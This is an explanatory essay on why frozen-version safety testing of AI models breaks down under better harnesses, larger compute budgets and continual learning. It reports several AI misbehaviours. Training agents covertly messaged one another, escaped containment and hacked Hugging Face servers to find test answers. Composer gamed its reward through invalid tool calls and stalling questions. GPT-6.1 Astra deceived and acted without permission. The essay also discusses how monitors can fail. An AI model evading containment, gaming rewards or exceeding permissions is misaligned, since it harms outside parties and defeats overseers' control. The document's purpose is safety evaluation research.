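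In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official software, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the history. With both settings changed, the same model scored 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product Codex already use these settings, so the higher score better reflects the performance customers get.

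ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same simple interface, and it now publishes both results. The Standard harness makes sense for comparing models, but the higher score matters more for judging danger because an attacker will use whatever software works best.

People can easily mix up the two kinds of score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the press widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and admits that TNW did so too. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%. Of the 92-point difference, about 55 points came from the new version and 37 from the change of harness.

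If a safety team tests a model with weak software, its report will understate what the model can do, and the model will appear to grow more capable when somebody builds better software. A defender of fixed versions could fairly say that Astra's weights had the ability all along and the Standard harness hid it, so capability still enters only through training, but this doesn't help a team that has to decide about a release.

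### When only the instructions change

A change in the standing instructions can alter a model's propensities without adding any ability. In July 2025, after the update mentioned earlier, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and said that the update had affected the code around the bot, not the language model. The update, which was live for 16 hours, had brought back old instructions telling Grok to be blunt and to match the tone of the posts it was answering.

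Someone who tested the same weights a week earlier, under other instructions, could have found nothing wrong. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) similarly concludes that safety benchmark scores from questions sent directly to a model do not carry over to products that put a scaffold around it. Part of the problem is that APIs have only one place for standing instructions. Developers use it for both safety rules and scaffold configuration, and they can't mark a safety rule as one that the scaffold must not override.

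Companies can reverse a bad instruction much faster than they can retrain a model. But testers can't know which instructions thousands of businesses will write. They can test a model's capabilities by giving it the best available tools, but there is no equivalent test for its propensities, since a scaffold that makes an agent better at its work might also make it either more honest or less honest.

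### How well testers allow for later gains

The usual reply is that weights still limit what a scaffold can achieve, so testers can examine a new version carefully and allow for scaffolds that people will build later. Goemans and colleagues partly accept this, noting that the best-known scaffolds, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also supports the reply, since even with OpenAI's settings it was below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

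However, Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own agent software, compared with an official score of 30.16%. If that is right, a model that seemed far behind Astra needed only better software to catch up. But the figure comes from the software's makers and needs independent confirmation.

Goemans and colleagues add that the best models may keep the highest scores while cheaper ones give more and more people access to dangerous abilities. They cite a Qwen model with only four billion weights that matched OpenAI's o3-mini by combining many of its own attempts.

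Davidson and colleagues recommended in 2023 that testers use the best available tools and prompts, treat the result as a lower limit on the model's capability, and add a safety buffer by acting before the model reaches a level that worries them. Anthropic's policy that year, for instance, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a danger threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

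Some of these allowances have turned out to be too small. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines the limit testers put on the tokens an agent may use per task. AISI's earlier research had allowed 2.5 million. AISI measures a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. When it raised the limit to 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon of the best models on hacking tasks rose from about two hours to about 14. At the smaller limit, horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months. A sevenfold difference is 2.8 doublings, so testers who used the smaller limit were underestimating the best models by about 13 months of progress.

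The 14-hour figure is rough, since the longest task in the suite took 12 hours at the time of an earlier AISI analysis. A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a task takes a person. No model AISI tested could finish a simulated attack that takes a human expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

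Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older models do, so a buffer that was adequate for one version may be too small for the next. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that testers report scores across a wide range of budgets and compare model generations at the same budgets. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones.

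Bigger budgets don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. AISI thinks that extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code. Testers may therefore need a much larger buffer for hacking than for medical advice.

Developers have also explained their buffers poorly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 25% for how well it described its allowance for improvements after training. The company mentioned a safety buffer but gave too little detail about the improvements or forecasts behind it.

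Inference gains follow curves that testers can extrapolate, but systems gains are harder to forecast because they depend on someone having a good idea. A developer that hosts its model can watch for dangerous new uses and restrict access, so its buffer can be smaller. It can't do either once people have downloaded the weights.

### Steady progress and sudden jumps

Testers plan for a new version based on how the last one did, which works well if progress is steady. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, for example, a version released two months after its predecessor should have a horizon about a third longer. Testers can add somewhat longer tasks to the old set and expect to find the new model's limit.

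AISI's trend for models' hacking ability held from late 2024 until Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did significantly better than the trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of faster growth. Both models succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI couldn't measure how far above the trend they were.

OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3 also look like a jump in percentage terms, but they rise evenly in log odds. Under the Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%, and ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do. Log odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score as a fraction, and they stretch out differences between scores near 0% or 100%. On this scale the three scores are −5.5, −2.5 and 0.5, so both increases are about 3.

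On that scale, Astra was no bigger a step than Sol. The pattern may be a coincidence, since it covers only three models and the ARC score measures efficiency as well as success. Still, the example shows how a regular improvement can look small at first and enormous later on the same test.

Long tasks can produce a jump in another way. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model must complete all of them, and each succeeds or fails independently.

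| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

A model that improves modestly on each step of an attack goes from almost never finishing to finishing half the time. Real agents can retry failed steps, so these numbers won't match any actual test. But testers who recorded only completed attacks would be surprised by the change, which they could have anticipated by also recording the success rate on each step.

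Averages can also hide regressions. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. Propensities may change even less regularly. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test of whether models exceed their permissions, but its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, behaved worse. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal account in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's tests caught this before release, but a team that had skipped them because GPT-6 Astra did well would have missed it.

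### Models that the public never sees

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so the public Astra versions go straight from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2. The company told the Journal that it hoped to train the same base model further and build later GPT-6 models from it, so a withheld model can still shape later releases.

There are also more routine reasons why developers have models that outsiders can't test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how researchers train and test a model in closed environments, then employees use it for practical work before the public gets access. At any moment, the best model inside the company may be a version or more ahead of the best one on sale. As the last section described, METR found faster progress at Anthropic when it included unreleased models, but this doesn't show how large the gap is at a given time.

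Safety measures can widen the gap between the capabilities of released and unreleased models. If a company holds a model back for three months to work on its alignment, outsiders spend those months testing an older one. The delay may well be right, but while it lasts, public scores are a less accurate measure of the capabilities that already exist.

Internal use can also improve safety testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had trained to work on tasks for a long time. When a limited group of employees used it, it failed in ways the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and monitoring, and then let some employees use it again. A longer test before internal use might have found some of these problems, but people doing real work produce situations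 that testers don't think of.

Rules and company policies developed mainly around public release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to released models, but to internal ones only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. The American state laws require summaries of the risks from internal use, but an official who reads one every three months is unlikely to learn of a problem in time to stop it.

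### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack happened while OpenAI was testing how dangerous its models were. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to training runs in May and June for research models that the company did not plan to release. OpenAI intended most of the agents in these runs to work separately, without internet access. Some found ways to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service and to reach the internet through it.

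Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. A team saw some of this behaviour in late May, but the people who later handled an outage on the service did not understand its importance. On 4 July the agents' activity made the service fail. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July agents had set up a new message board.

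In the test, agents had to exploit weaknesses in software and retrieve a hidden answer. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and they began to look for the answers elsewhere, including on the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Between 10 and 13 July they used stolen credentials and security flaws to take control of some of these servers and obtain a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July.

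Many of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read about the test online and believed that its grading program would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's copy of the program didn't check this, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

An unreleased model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol drove most of the attack. Sol agents also took part, so some of the harm came from a model that outsiders had tested. But both models ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and Hugging Face would not have learned of the threat from any outside report on a released version.

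The damage was serious for the company but far from a catastrophe, and OpenAI called it a warning shot. The attack also shows that the conditions that give the most accurate picture of a dangerous model are the ones in which it is most likely to do damage. To find out everything a model can do, testers reduce its safeguards, give it hard tasks and let it use a lot of computing power, as AISI recommends. OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning effort were mainly responsible for the attack. Testers therefore need stronger containment as their tests improve.

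### Safety cases for training runs

A model's weights also change throughout training, so the advantages of a fixed version begin only when the developer freezes a snapshot. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages became more common over a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack.

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an aspiration and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are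 in those industries, because each new level of capability brings surprises.

OpenAI's safety case would cover a training process whose result nobody has seen yet, whereas an ordinary safety case covers a finished system in a known setting. 卜 describes the requirements in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The case has to explain how the training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors the model during the run. Another employee looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.

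Approval can also lapse. If staff don't respond to a high-priority alarm within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a new problem that undermines the argument, such as a security flaw in the containment, OpenAI has to be ready to pause every run that relies on that argument. After a serious incident, the company would investigate the cause and publish the results.

Under these rules, the message board that staff saw in May would have been evidence against the containment argument. Whether anyone would have paused the run depends on whether the report reached the reviewers, and OpenAI's process failed at that step.

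The reviewers all work for the company and know how a pause can hurt it. OpenAI has said that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether rivals applied similar standards. Its proposal gives internal oversight bodies and auditors access to the safety cases, but outsiders would mostly see the results after something went wrong. The American state laws don't require developers to get approval before continuing a run, so for now OpenAI can change or drop its rules.

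A developer can still test a model during training much as it would test successive releases, by saving a checkpoint every few days, running the same tests on each and comparing the results. Each test covers only that checkpoint, and the model may learn something new before the next one. But the cheating at OpenAI increased during the run, and the company measured this only afterwards. Regular tests might have shown the increase while there was still time to stop the run.

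## What happens when versions change daily or learning never stops?

A developer can move from batch retraining to continual learning just by shortening the time between updates. A company that replaces its model every six months is doing batch retraining. If it replaces the model every week, then every night, then every ten minutes, each replacement is still a frozen snapshot, but users get something close to a model that learns from them all the time. Safety testers need to know how the time between updates compares with the time a test takes.

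Suppose outside evaluators start work on the day a version comes out and need three weeks to test it and write their report. If the developer releases a new checkpoint every six hours, 84 newer versions will have come out by the time the report is finished.

| Time between updates | Newer versions out when the report appears | Share of the version's public life that the report covers |
|---|---|---|
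| Six months | 0 | 88% |
| One month | 0 | 30% |
| One week | 3 | None |
| One day | 21 | None |
| Six hours | 84 | None |
| Two hours | 252 | None |

The evaluators could finish before release if the developer held every checkpoint back for three weeks. They would then have 84 evaluations under way at any time, and the public would get a tested version every six hours, each one three weeks old. This would be very expensive, and it would defeat the purpose of updating so often, which is to get users' reactions to the newest checkpoint.

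### Cursor's models

Cursor retrains Tab, its code suggestion tool, on users' reactions several times a day. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed one and a half to two hours to roll out a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step.

Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. The model earns 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

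0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when the programmer is more than 25% likely to accept it. This is a good way to make Tab less annoying. But a suggestion that contains a security hole earns the same 0.75 as a safe one if the programmer doesn't notice.

The training method also requires quick releases because it works properly only with data from the model that the team is training. Once the weights change, users' earlier reactions belong to a different model, so the team has to release the new checkpoint to users before it can take the next step. If evaluators held each checkpoint for three weeks, the team would have to wait that long between steps or train on stale data. Jain describes no safety tests between training and release. Tab's task is narrow, though, and programmers see each suggestion before they accept it.

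Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can do more damage because it edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended the method to it. The team collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current checkpoint, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through several sets of tests, including CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so the tests must take less time than that.

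Cursor also measured the agent's usefulness in ordinary use. In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Jackson and colleagues describe the tests before release as a check for regressions, and don't mention any that look for dangerous abilities.

Cursor describes two ways in which Composer learned to cheat. Cursor originally threw away training examples in which the agent had made an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command. Composer learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid the penalty. The team fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It would have edited less and less if the team hadn't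 noticed through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model is less likely to get away with cheating when it is trained on real users than in a simulation, because people who want their work done will complain. This is convincing for faults that users dislike, but complaints don't help with faults that users like. For example, people seemed to prefer OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update in A/B tests.

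Composer has named versions, such as Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on the same open checkpoint, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It also has more frequent checkpoints, which go to people who use Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether these users can find out which checkpoint gave them an answer. With a new checkpoint every five hours, a researcher who reported testing "Auto, March 2026" could have used any of about 150.

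### Grok 4.20 and weekly upgrades

In 2026, xAI also tried faster updates. It released Grok 4.20 as a public beta on 17 February and a second beta on 3 March, and by 18 March Musk had confirmed that upgrades would continue weekly, according to BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog. Users had to opt in, and Musk had promised release notes with each update. BASENOR's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* guesses from the weekly schedule that xAI was using either continuous learning or rapid fine-tuning.

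xAI planned to publish official benchmark results when the beta ended, so people were using the weekly versions before they could see official scores. Asking users to opt in is fair to the users. It does nothing for anyone else whom a faulty version might harm.

Outsiders would also have had trouble naming the version they had used. xAI's documentation page *Grok 4.20* lists 15 aliases for one reasoning model, grok-4.20-0309-reasoning. Two of the aliases contain 0304, which looks like the date of an earlier beta. Software that still requests the 0304 beta now gets the model dated 0309. The two may have the same weights, but if they don't, a researcher who repeated an early-March test under the original model name would be testing a different model, with no "latest" in the name to show that it could change.

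According to xAI's *Inference API*, software can request a list of models with each one's aliases and fingerprint, an identifying code. A tester who saved the fingerprint with every result could later check whether it had changed, but this helps only if xAI changes the fingerprint whenever it changes the weights.

The weekly upgrades didn't replace ordinary releases. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* lists the model as generally available from 14 April. In July, after acquiring Cursor, Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5, which it had trained alongside Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The company still launched its main model under a version number, even though it now owned a product that changed several times a day.

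### Small losses that add up

When a developer updates a model frequently, comparing each checkpoint only with the one before it can miss a series of tiny losses in safety. Suppose a model helps with 1% of harmful requests, and each update adds 0.05 percentage points. By the formula for comparing two versions, reliably detecting a rise from 1% to 1.05% would take about 640,000 trials per checkpoint, which nobody will run every six hours. After 84 updates the rate is 5.2%, and about 260 trials would reveal the difference from the original model.

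The developer should therefore keep one tested checkpoint and compare each later checkpoint with both that one and the one just before it. The FDA's rule for medical devices that change under an approved plan works the same way.

Losses add up like this only if the updates keep pushing in the same direction. If each one moved the rate up or down by 0.05 points at random, the typical change after 84 updates would be 0.05 × √84, or about half a point. Training on users' approval gives some reason to expect a steady push toward fewer refusals, since refusals tend to annoy people. Cursor saw a similar drift when Composer asked questions more and more often.

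Frequent updates also have advantages for safety. If a test raises a false alarm, the developer loses only six hours by going back to the previous checkpoint, whereas withdrawing a major release is expensive and embarrassing. And if the developer has saved all 84 checkpoints, it can find where a fault began with seven tests. It tests the middle checkpoint first, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. This assumes the fault persists once it appears.

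### When every user has a different model

At any moment, most Composer users on Auto presumably share one or a few checkpoints, so the developer knows which models to test. This would no longer be true if each user's copy learned separately. With a million users, testing every copy on 3,000 requests would take three billion requests, and the copies would change again before the test ended.

Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that testing after every change would be ideal but conclude that it isn't feasible for such systems. Older learning systems were easier to test because they had a single, well-defined task. Evaluators can run the same short test on a program that only learns to recognise handwriting after every update. A general assistant has no short list of tasks to check, and the number of copies multiplies the work.

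Testers could examine a random sample instead. If they checked 300 copies and found none dangerous, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were dangerous, by the rule of three. With a million users, there could still be up to 10,000 dangerous copies. Sampling would be a good way to find a change that affects many people, such as a general loss of caution, but it would probably miss the few copies that somebody had deliberately corrupted. Testers could look harder at unusual copies, but first they would need a way to recognise them.

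Testing a copy that learns from everything is also difficult in practice, because it would learn from the test. Testers would have to work on a duplicate with its learning switched off. The duplicate might contain confidential information from its user, such as medical details or a company's plans. A regulator might well have the right to inspect a developer's released model but not a particular person's assistant.

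Continual learning also weakens the usual second line of defence, which is monitoring the system's output. Developers tune their monitors on the released checkpoint. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a monitor of a model's written reasoning might keep raising alarms about things the system has since learned to handle correctly, and might miss new kinds of failure as the reasoning changes. Suppose an assistant at a security company picks up the staff's habit of calling an authorised test "the break-in". A monitor tuned on the original checkpoint could flag every harmless mention, and staff would learn to ignore its alerts.

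### Testing where a system may be heading

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing a learning system's trajectory, meaning how its behavioural profile changes over time. The profile is a set of scores for the system's capabilities and propensities, and it stays fixed if the model is frozen. Before release, evaluators would try to estimate which profiles the system could reach and how likely each one is. After release, they would try to forecast which profile each copy was heading towards, so that someone could intervene before it got there.

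The map comes from a trajectory elicitation sandbox, a closed environment in which copies of the system gain months' worth of experience. Evaluators can write the experience themselves, which suits deliberate attacks, or use simulated users who respond to what the system does. They can also let the system choose its next step, such as which tool to use. The system gets feedback from fixed rules, simulated people or its own review of its work. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause its learning, test it and record the profile.

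Evaluators of the imaginary CodeBot might create 200 copies and give each the equivalent of six months of work, with 50 copies each assigned to security researchers, web developers, students, and users who push back against every refusal. Pausing each copy once a simulated week to run 3,000 test requests would take 15.6 million requests in total. Testing a million real copies just once would take almost 200 times as many. The evaluators might learn that copies working with students barely change, while those working with argumentative users refuse much less often after three months.

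These results would also provide training data for a predictive monitor. For each pause, the evaluators know the system's state, what it experienced next and what its profile became. A separate program could learn to predict the new profile from the state and the experience. It would then read a deployed copy's state and estimate, for instance, a 30% chance that the copy will stop refusing to write malware within a month. It should also report its uncertainty and raise an alarm when a copy becomes hard to predict or when its inputs look like an attack.

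Developers would probably use the map and the forecasts for different threats. The map is most useful for ordinary use, because it shows how often normal experience leads to a dangerous state. Forecasts matter more against attackers, who choose unusual inputs, because a forecast can reveal an attack in progress. The map still helps there by showing how much effort an attacker would need to push a typical copy into a dangerous state.

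Pacchiardi and colleagues make their proposal in a position paper without experiments. As a small precedent, they cite a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates within one conversation, though predicting six months of changes to the weights is much harder. They also note that existing tests of continual learning cover narrow domains, and recommend that evaluators begin with systems that already keep notes, such as chatbots with memory.

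### Why the forecasts may fail

A predictive monitor relies on two copies ending up almost alike if they start almost alike and have almost the same experiences. Many physical systems don't behave this way. Meteorologists understand the equations for weather well, but tiny errors in today's measurements grow until the forecast is useless.

In a chaotic system, a small initial difference *d*₀ grows roughly as

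*d*(*t*) = *d*₀ e^(λ*t*)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, sets how fast it grows. Suppose differences between two copies of an assistant double every week, and a forecast becomes useless when the difference reaches 1. If the monitor measures the copy's state with an error of 0.001, the forecast lasts about ten weeks, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Measuring the state a thousand times more precisely would add only another ten weeks.

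Pacchiardi and colleagues think chaotic behavior is plausible for continual learners but don't show that it happens. Updates to notes and weights are complicated and nonlinear, and so are users' reactions to what the system does. Randomness doesn't rule out chaos, because random systems can also be chaotic. Users might make a copy more stable by correcting it whenever it strays, or less stable by reacting unpredictably.

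The map can also fail because a system may have several stable end states, which mathematicians call attractors. Suppose a coding assistant writes itself a note that a user prefers quick fixes to careful ones. Because of the note, it offers quick fixes, the user accepts them, and the assistant adds a similar note. After a few months it habitually skips tests. Another copy might write the opposite note in its first week and become more and more careful. Evaluators who had seen only careful copies would have no sign that the careless end state existed.

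Suppose one copy in a thousand ends up in a dangerous state. A sandbox with 300 copies would miss this about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰), and a service with a million users would have about a thousand such copies. The 74% figure assumes that simulated users behave like real ones. An attacker would make matters worse by looking for inputs the evaluators hadn't tried, and the copy might stay in the dangerous state long after the attack ended.

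With both obstacles, it is much easier to find a problem than to rule one out. Two copies that start alike and end far apart show that small differences can grow, and one careless copy shows that a careless end state is possible. No number of well-behaved copies proves that the remaining possibilities are safe. The sandbox is still useful for a release decision, because a developer that sees its assistant become dangerous in simulation has good reason to hold it back.

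Pacchiardi and colleagues would like developers to design learning methods that are easier to predict. For example, a contractive update rule makes differences between copies shrink when the copies have the same experience. If every update cut the difference by 10%, less than a tenth of it would remain after 22 updates. But the effect of any single lesson would fade at the same rate, so the assistant would forget what its user taught it a few weeks earlier. Built-in goals also involve a trade-off. A curious system visits more states during testing but is harder to predict, while one that avoids surprises is steadier but may get stuck.

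The paper also considers the objection that no general-purpose learning system can avoid both obstacles. It accepts that this may be true and says that only experiments can settle the question. If the objection is right, prediction can play only a small part, and safety will depend on limiting how far a system can move from a tested version.

### Limits on drift from a tested checkpoint

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests drift bounds, rules that keep a learning model within a measurable distance of its evaluated state and require a new evaluation if it goes further. Its proposal doesn't settle how to measure the distance. A natural candidate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

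*D* = Σ *q*(*x*) ln(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*))

Here *p*(*x*) is the tested checkpoint's probability of giving answer *x*, *q*(*x*) is the current model's, and the sum runs over all possible answers. If the two models behave identically, *D* is zero.

Even a strict limit on *D* can allow a large change in rare behaviour. Suppose the tested checkpoint gives dangerous answers to 0.1% of a certain kind of request, and the rules allow a divergence of 0.1 per answer, which is only 0.0002 per token for a 500-token answer. The current model could then give dangerous answers to about 3.7% of those requests, 37 times as many, without breaking the rules. If the developer measured *D* on ordinary conversations, where dangerous requests hardly occur, the limit would give even less protection.

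*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) provides real figures on how much an average can hide. Thomson Reuters, the news and legal information company, worked with Imperial College London and others to retrain the open model Qwen3.5-397B for legal, tax and journalistic work. The researchers call their method continual learning, but the training happened in stages before release, so it was batch retraining in the sense used here. The final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. The researchers used the same tests and software to evaluate the starting checkpoint, Snowdon (a version of the starting model they had retrained to change its values) and the finished model, Thomson-1.0-Large.

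| Test (scores in %) | Starting checkpoint | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests except adversarial testing | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |
| Long legal tasks | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |

Chen and colleagues say they almost completely eliminated the forgetting that usually comes with specialised training, and the averages support them, but some safety scores fell. Snowdon did much worse than its starting checkpoint on robustness and adversarial testing, yet a drift limit based on the overall average would have passed it, because that average stayed within a point of the checkpoint's. Thomson's average on the three safety tests rose from 71.4 to 83.6 because its political neutrality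 score improved so much, even though the other two scores fell.

The robustness score of the team's smaller model rose from 48.7 to 56.3, while the larger model's fell after the same kind of training. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that was safe for one model will be safe for the next. Separate limits for each important behaviour are safer than one limit on the total distance. The researchers could see these changes because they kept the starting checkpoint and ran it beside the new one, and a developer of a continual learner could do the same.

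A developer could also enforce a drift limit while the model writes, by running the tested checkpoint alongside the learning one and adding up their divergence as an answer grew. Once the total passed the limit, the tested checkpoint would write the rest. To stay under the limit, the learning checkpoint would have to diverge mainly where its experience mattered most. The developer would pay to run two models, and a short dangerous answer might stay under the limit.

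### Logs, pauses and checks inside the network

When a limit shows that a model has changed, the developer needs to know why. The Oxford Martin group proposes that developers keep detailed logs of what a model learned after release. Suppose an assistant starts giving out customers' addresses in May. Investigators could use saved checkpoints to find the week when this began, but they would need the log to see which conversations had gone into that week's updates. Logs for a million personal copies would contain a lot of private information, so companies would need rules about who could read them and for how long.

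Pacchiardi and colleagues add circuit-breakers, which pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer predict a system's behaviour or detects it moving towards an untested region. They also suggest gated adaptation, which stops a system from gathering more experience than the monitor can reliably handle. If forecasts became useless after ten weeks, as in the earlier example, a company could pause each copy's learning after eight and test it before letting it continue. If a copy had already learned something dangerous, the company would also need an older checkpoint to return to. These measures are voluntary, and developers under commercial pressure might skip them.

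Another option is to check the model's internal workings. The Oxford Martin group suggests that if researchers had identified 50 features that make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those 50 after every batch of updates. This might take much less work than trying thousands of prompts, and it might give an earlier warning, since a mechanism could weaken for some time before the model's behaviour changed. But the tools for this don't exist yet. Researchers would have to show that the features were the whole mechanism, and that the learning process hadn't created a way to bypass them.

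The same group suggests dividing a model into a stable part that holds its safety behaviour and a plastic part that learns. Google's Titans, with its frozen core, has roughly this structure. With a fixed core, the developer can easily return to the tested model by resetting the plastic part. This doesn't guarantee safe behaviour between resets, because the plastic part still affects the answers and could learn to work around the core's refusals.

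The Oxford Martin group recommends that evaluators state how long they expect their results to hold. A report on a monthly release might be valid until the next version, and one on a learning system for a fixed number of updates or until the model drifted past a set limit. This would at least stop customers from relying on a test report that nobody had checked for a year.

### Readable notes and unlimited changes to the weights

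How hard it is to evaluate a system that keeps learning depends on where it stores what it learns. Suppose an AI office assistant is allowed to keep one page of notes about its employer while its weights stay fixed. The length of the page limits how much the assistant can change, and a supervisor can read the line "Mr Lee doesn't need receipts for expenses under £500", ask who told it that, and delete it. If the assistant instead changed its own weights, with no limit on the total change, it could drift arbitrarily far from the tested model, and the supervisor would see only the expense claims it had approved.

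A small added layer of weights limits how much a model can store, but people can't read it. Written notes can also be hard to supervise. An assistant could write thousands of pages, more than any supervisor has time to check, or use shorthand that only another copy would understand. Keeping notes readable therefore requires safeguards such as a size limit, a plain-language rule and another program that looks for suspicious entries.

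Notes also make it easier for bad habits to spread. An agent can copy a text file to other agents in seconds, and agents that share a file will all pick up the same mistake. Copying weights takes far more storage and usually more access. But the company can search the files for the mistake and delete it everywhere.

Weight changes may still be necessary for some work. A page of notes is probably enough to learn a company's expense rules, but it may not be enough to learn a new field of mathematics. If so, companies that want AI systems to do original research will have a strong reason to accept unlimited updates, and they may do so first where a model's abilities matter most. Developers could combine the methods, for example by storing permission and safety rules as text and skills in the weights. The text would be easy to check, though the weights might still affect how faithfully the model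 followed it.

Early choices could decide which approach becomes standard. Once companies have built tools for reading, searching and correcting notes, and staff rely on those tools to find out why an agent made a mistake, a system without readable notes would have to be much better to replace the one they have. Researchers who improve note-based learning now could therefore make unlimited weight updates less attractive later. This work would also make AI systems more capable, and it is hard to be sure that the gain in safety is worth it.

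### Releasing snapshots of a model that keeps learning

A developer could also keep the learning inside the company. One internal model would learn continuously, and at regular intervals the developer would freeze a copy, test it and release it as a version. If the developer froze a copy every four weeks and tested each one for three weeks, the public model would be three to seven weeks behind the internal one. Each copy would have a name and its own test report, and outsiders could compare it with the previous one as they do now.

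Customers would lose some of the benefit of continual learning, because they would all get the same weights and the assistant wouldn't learn their particular job between releases unless it kept notes. For many uses, a recent shared model with readable notes for each customer might be nearly as good. But if a rival released an open model that learned without limits and did the work much better, the developer would face pressure to let customers use its internal model.

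The arrangement mostly moves the risk inside the company. Employees would be using a model that changed every day and that no outsider had tested, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that an unreleased model can harm people outside the company. But the developer would have only one learner to watch, on its own computers. It could read the logs without intruding on customers' privacy, compare the learner with the last tested snapshot every night, and switch off its learning if the two differed too much.
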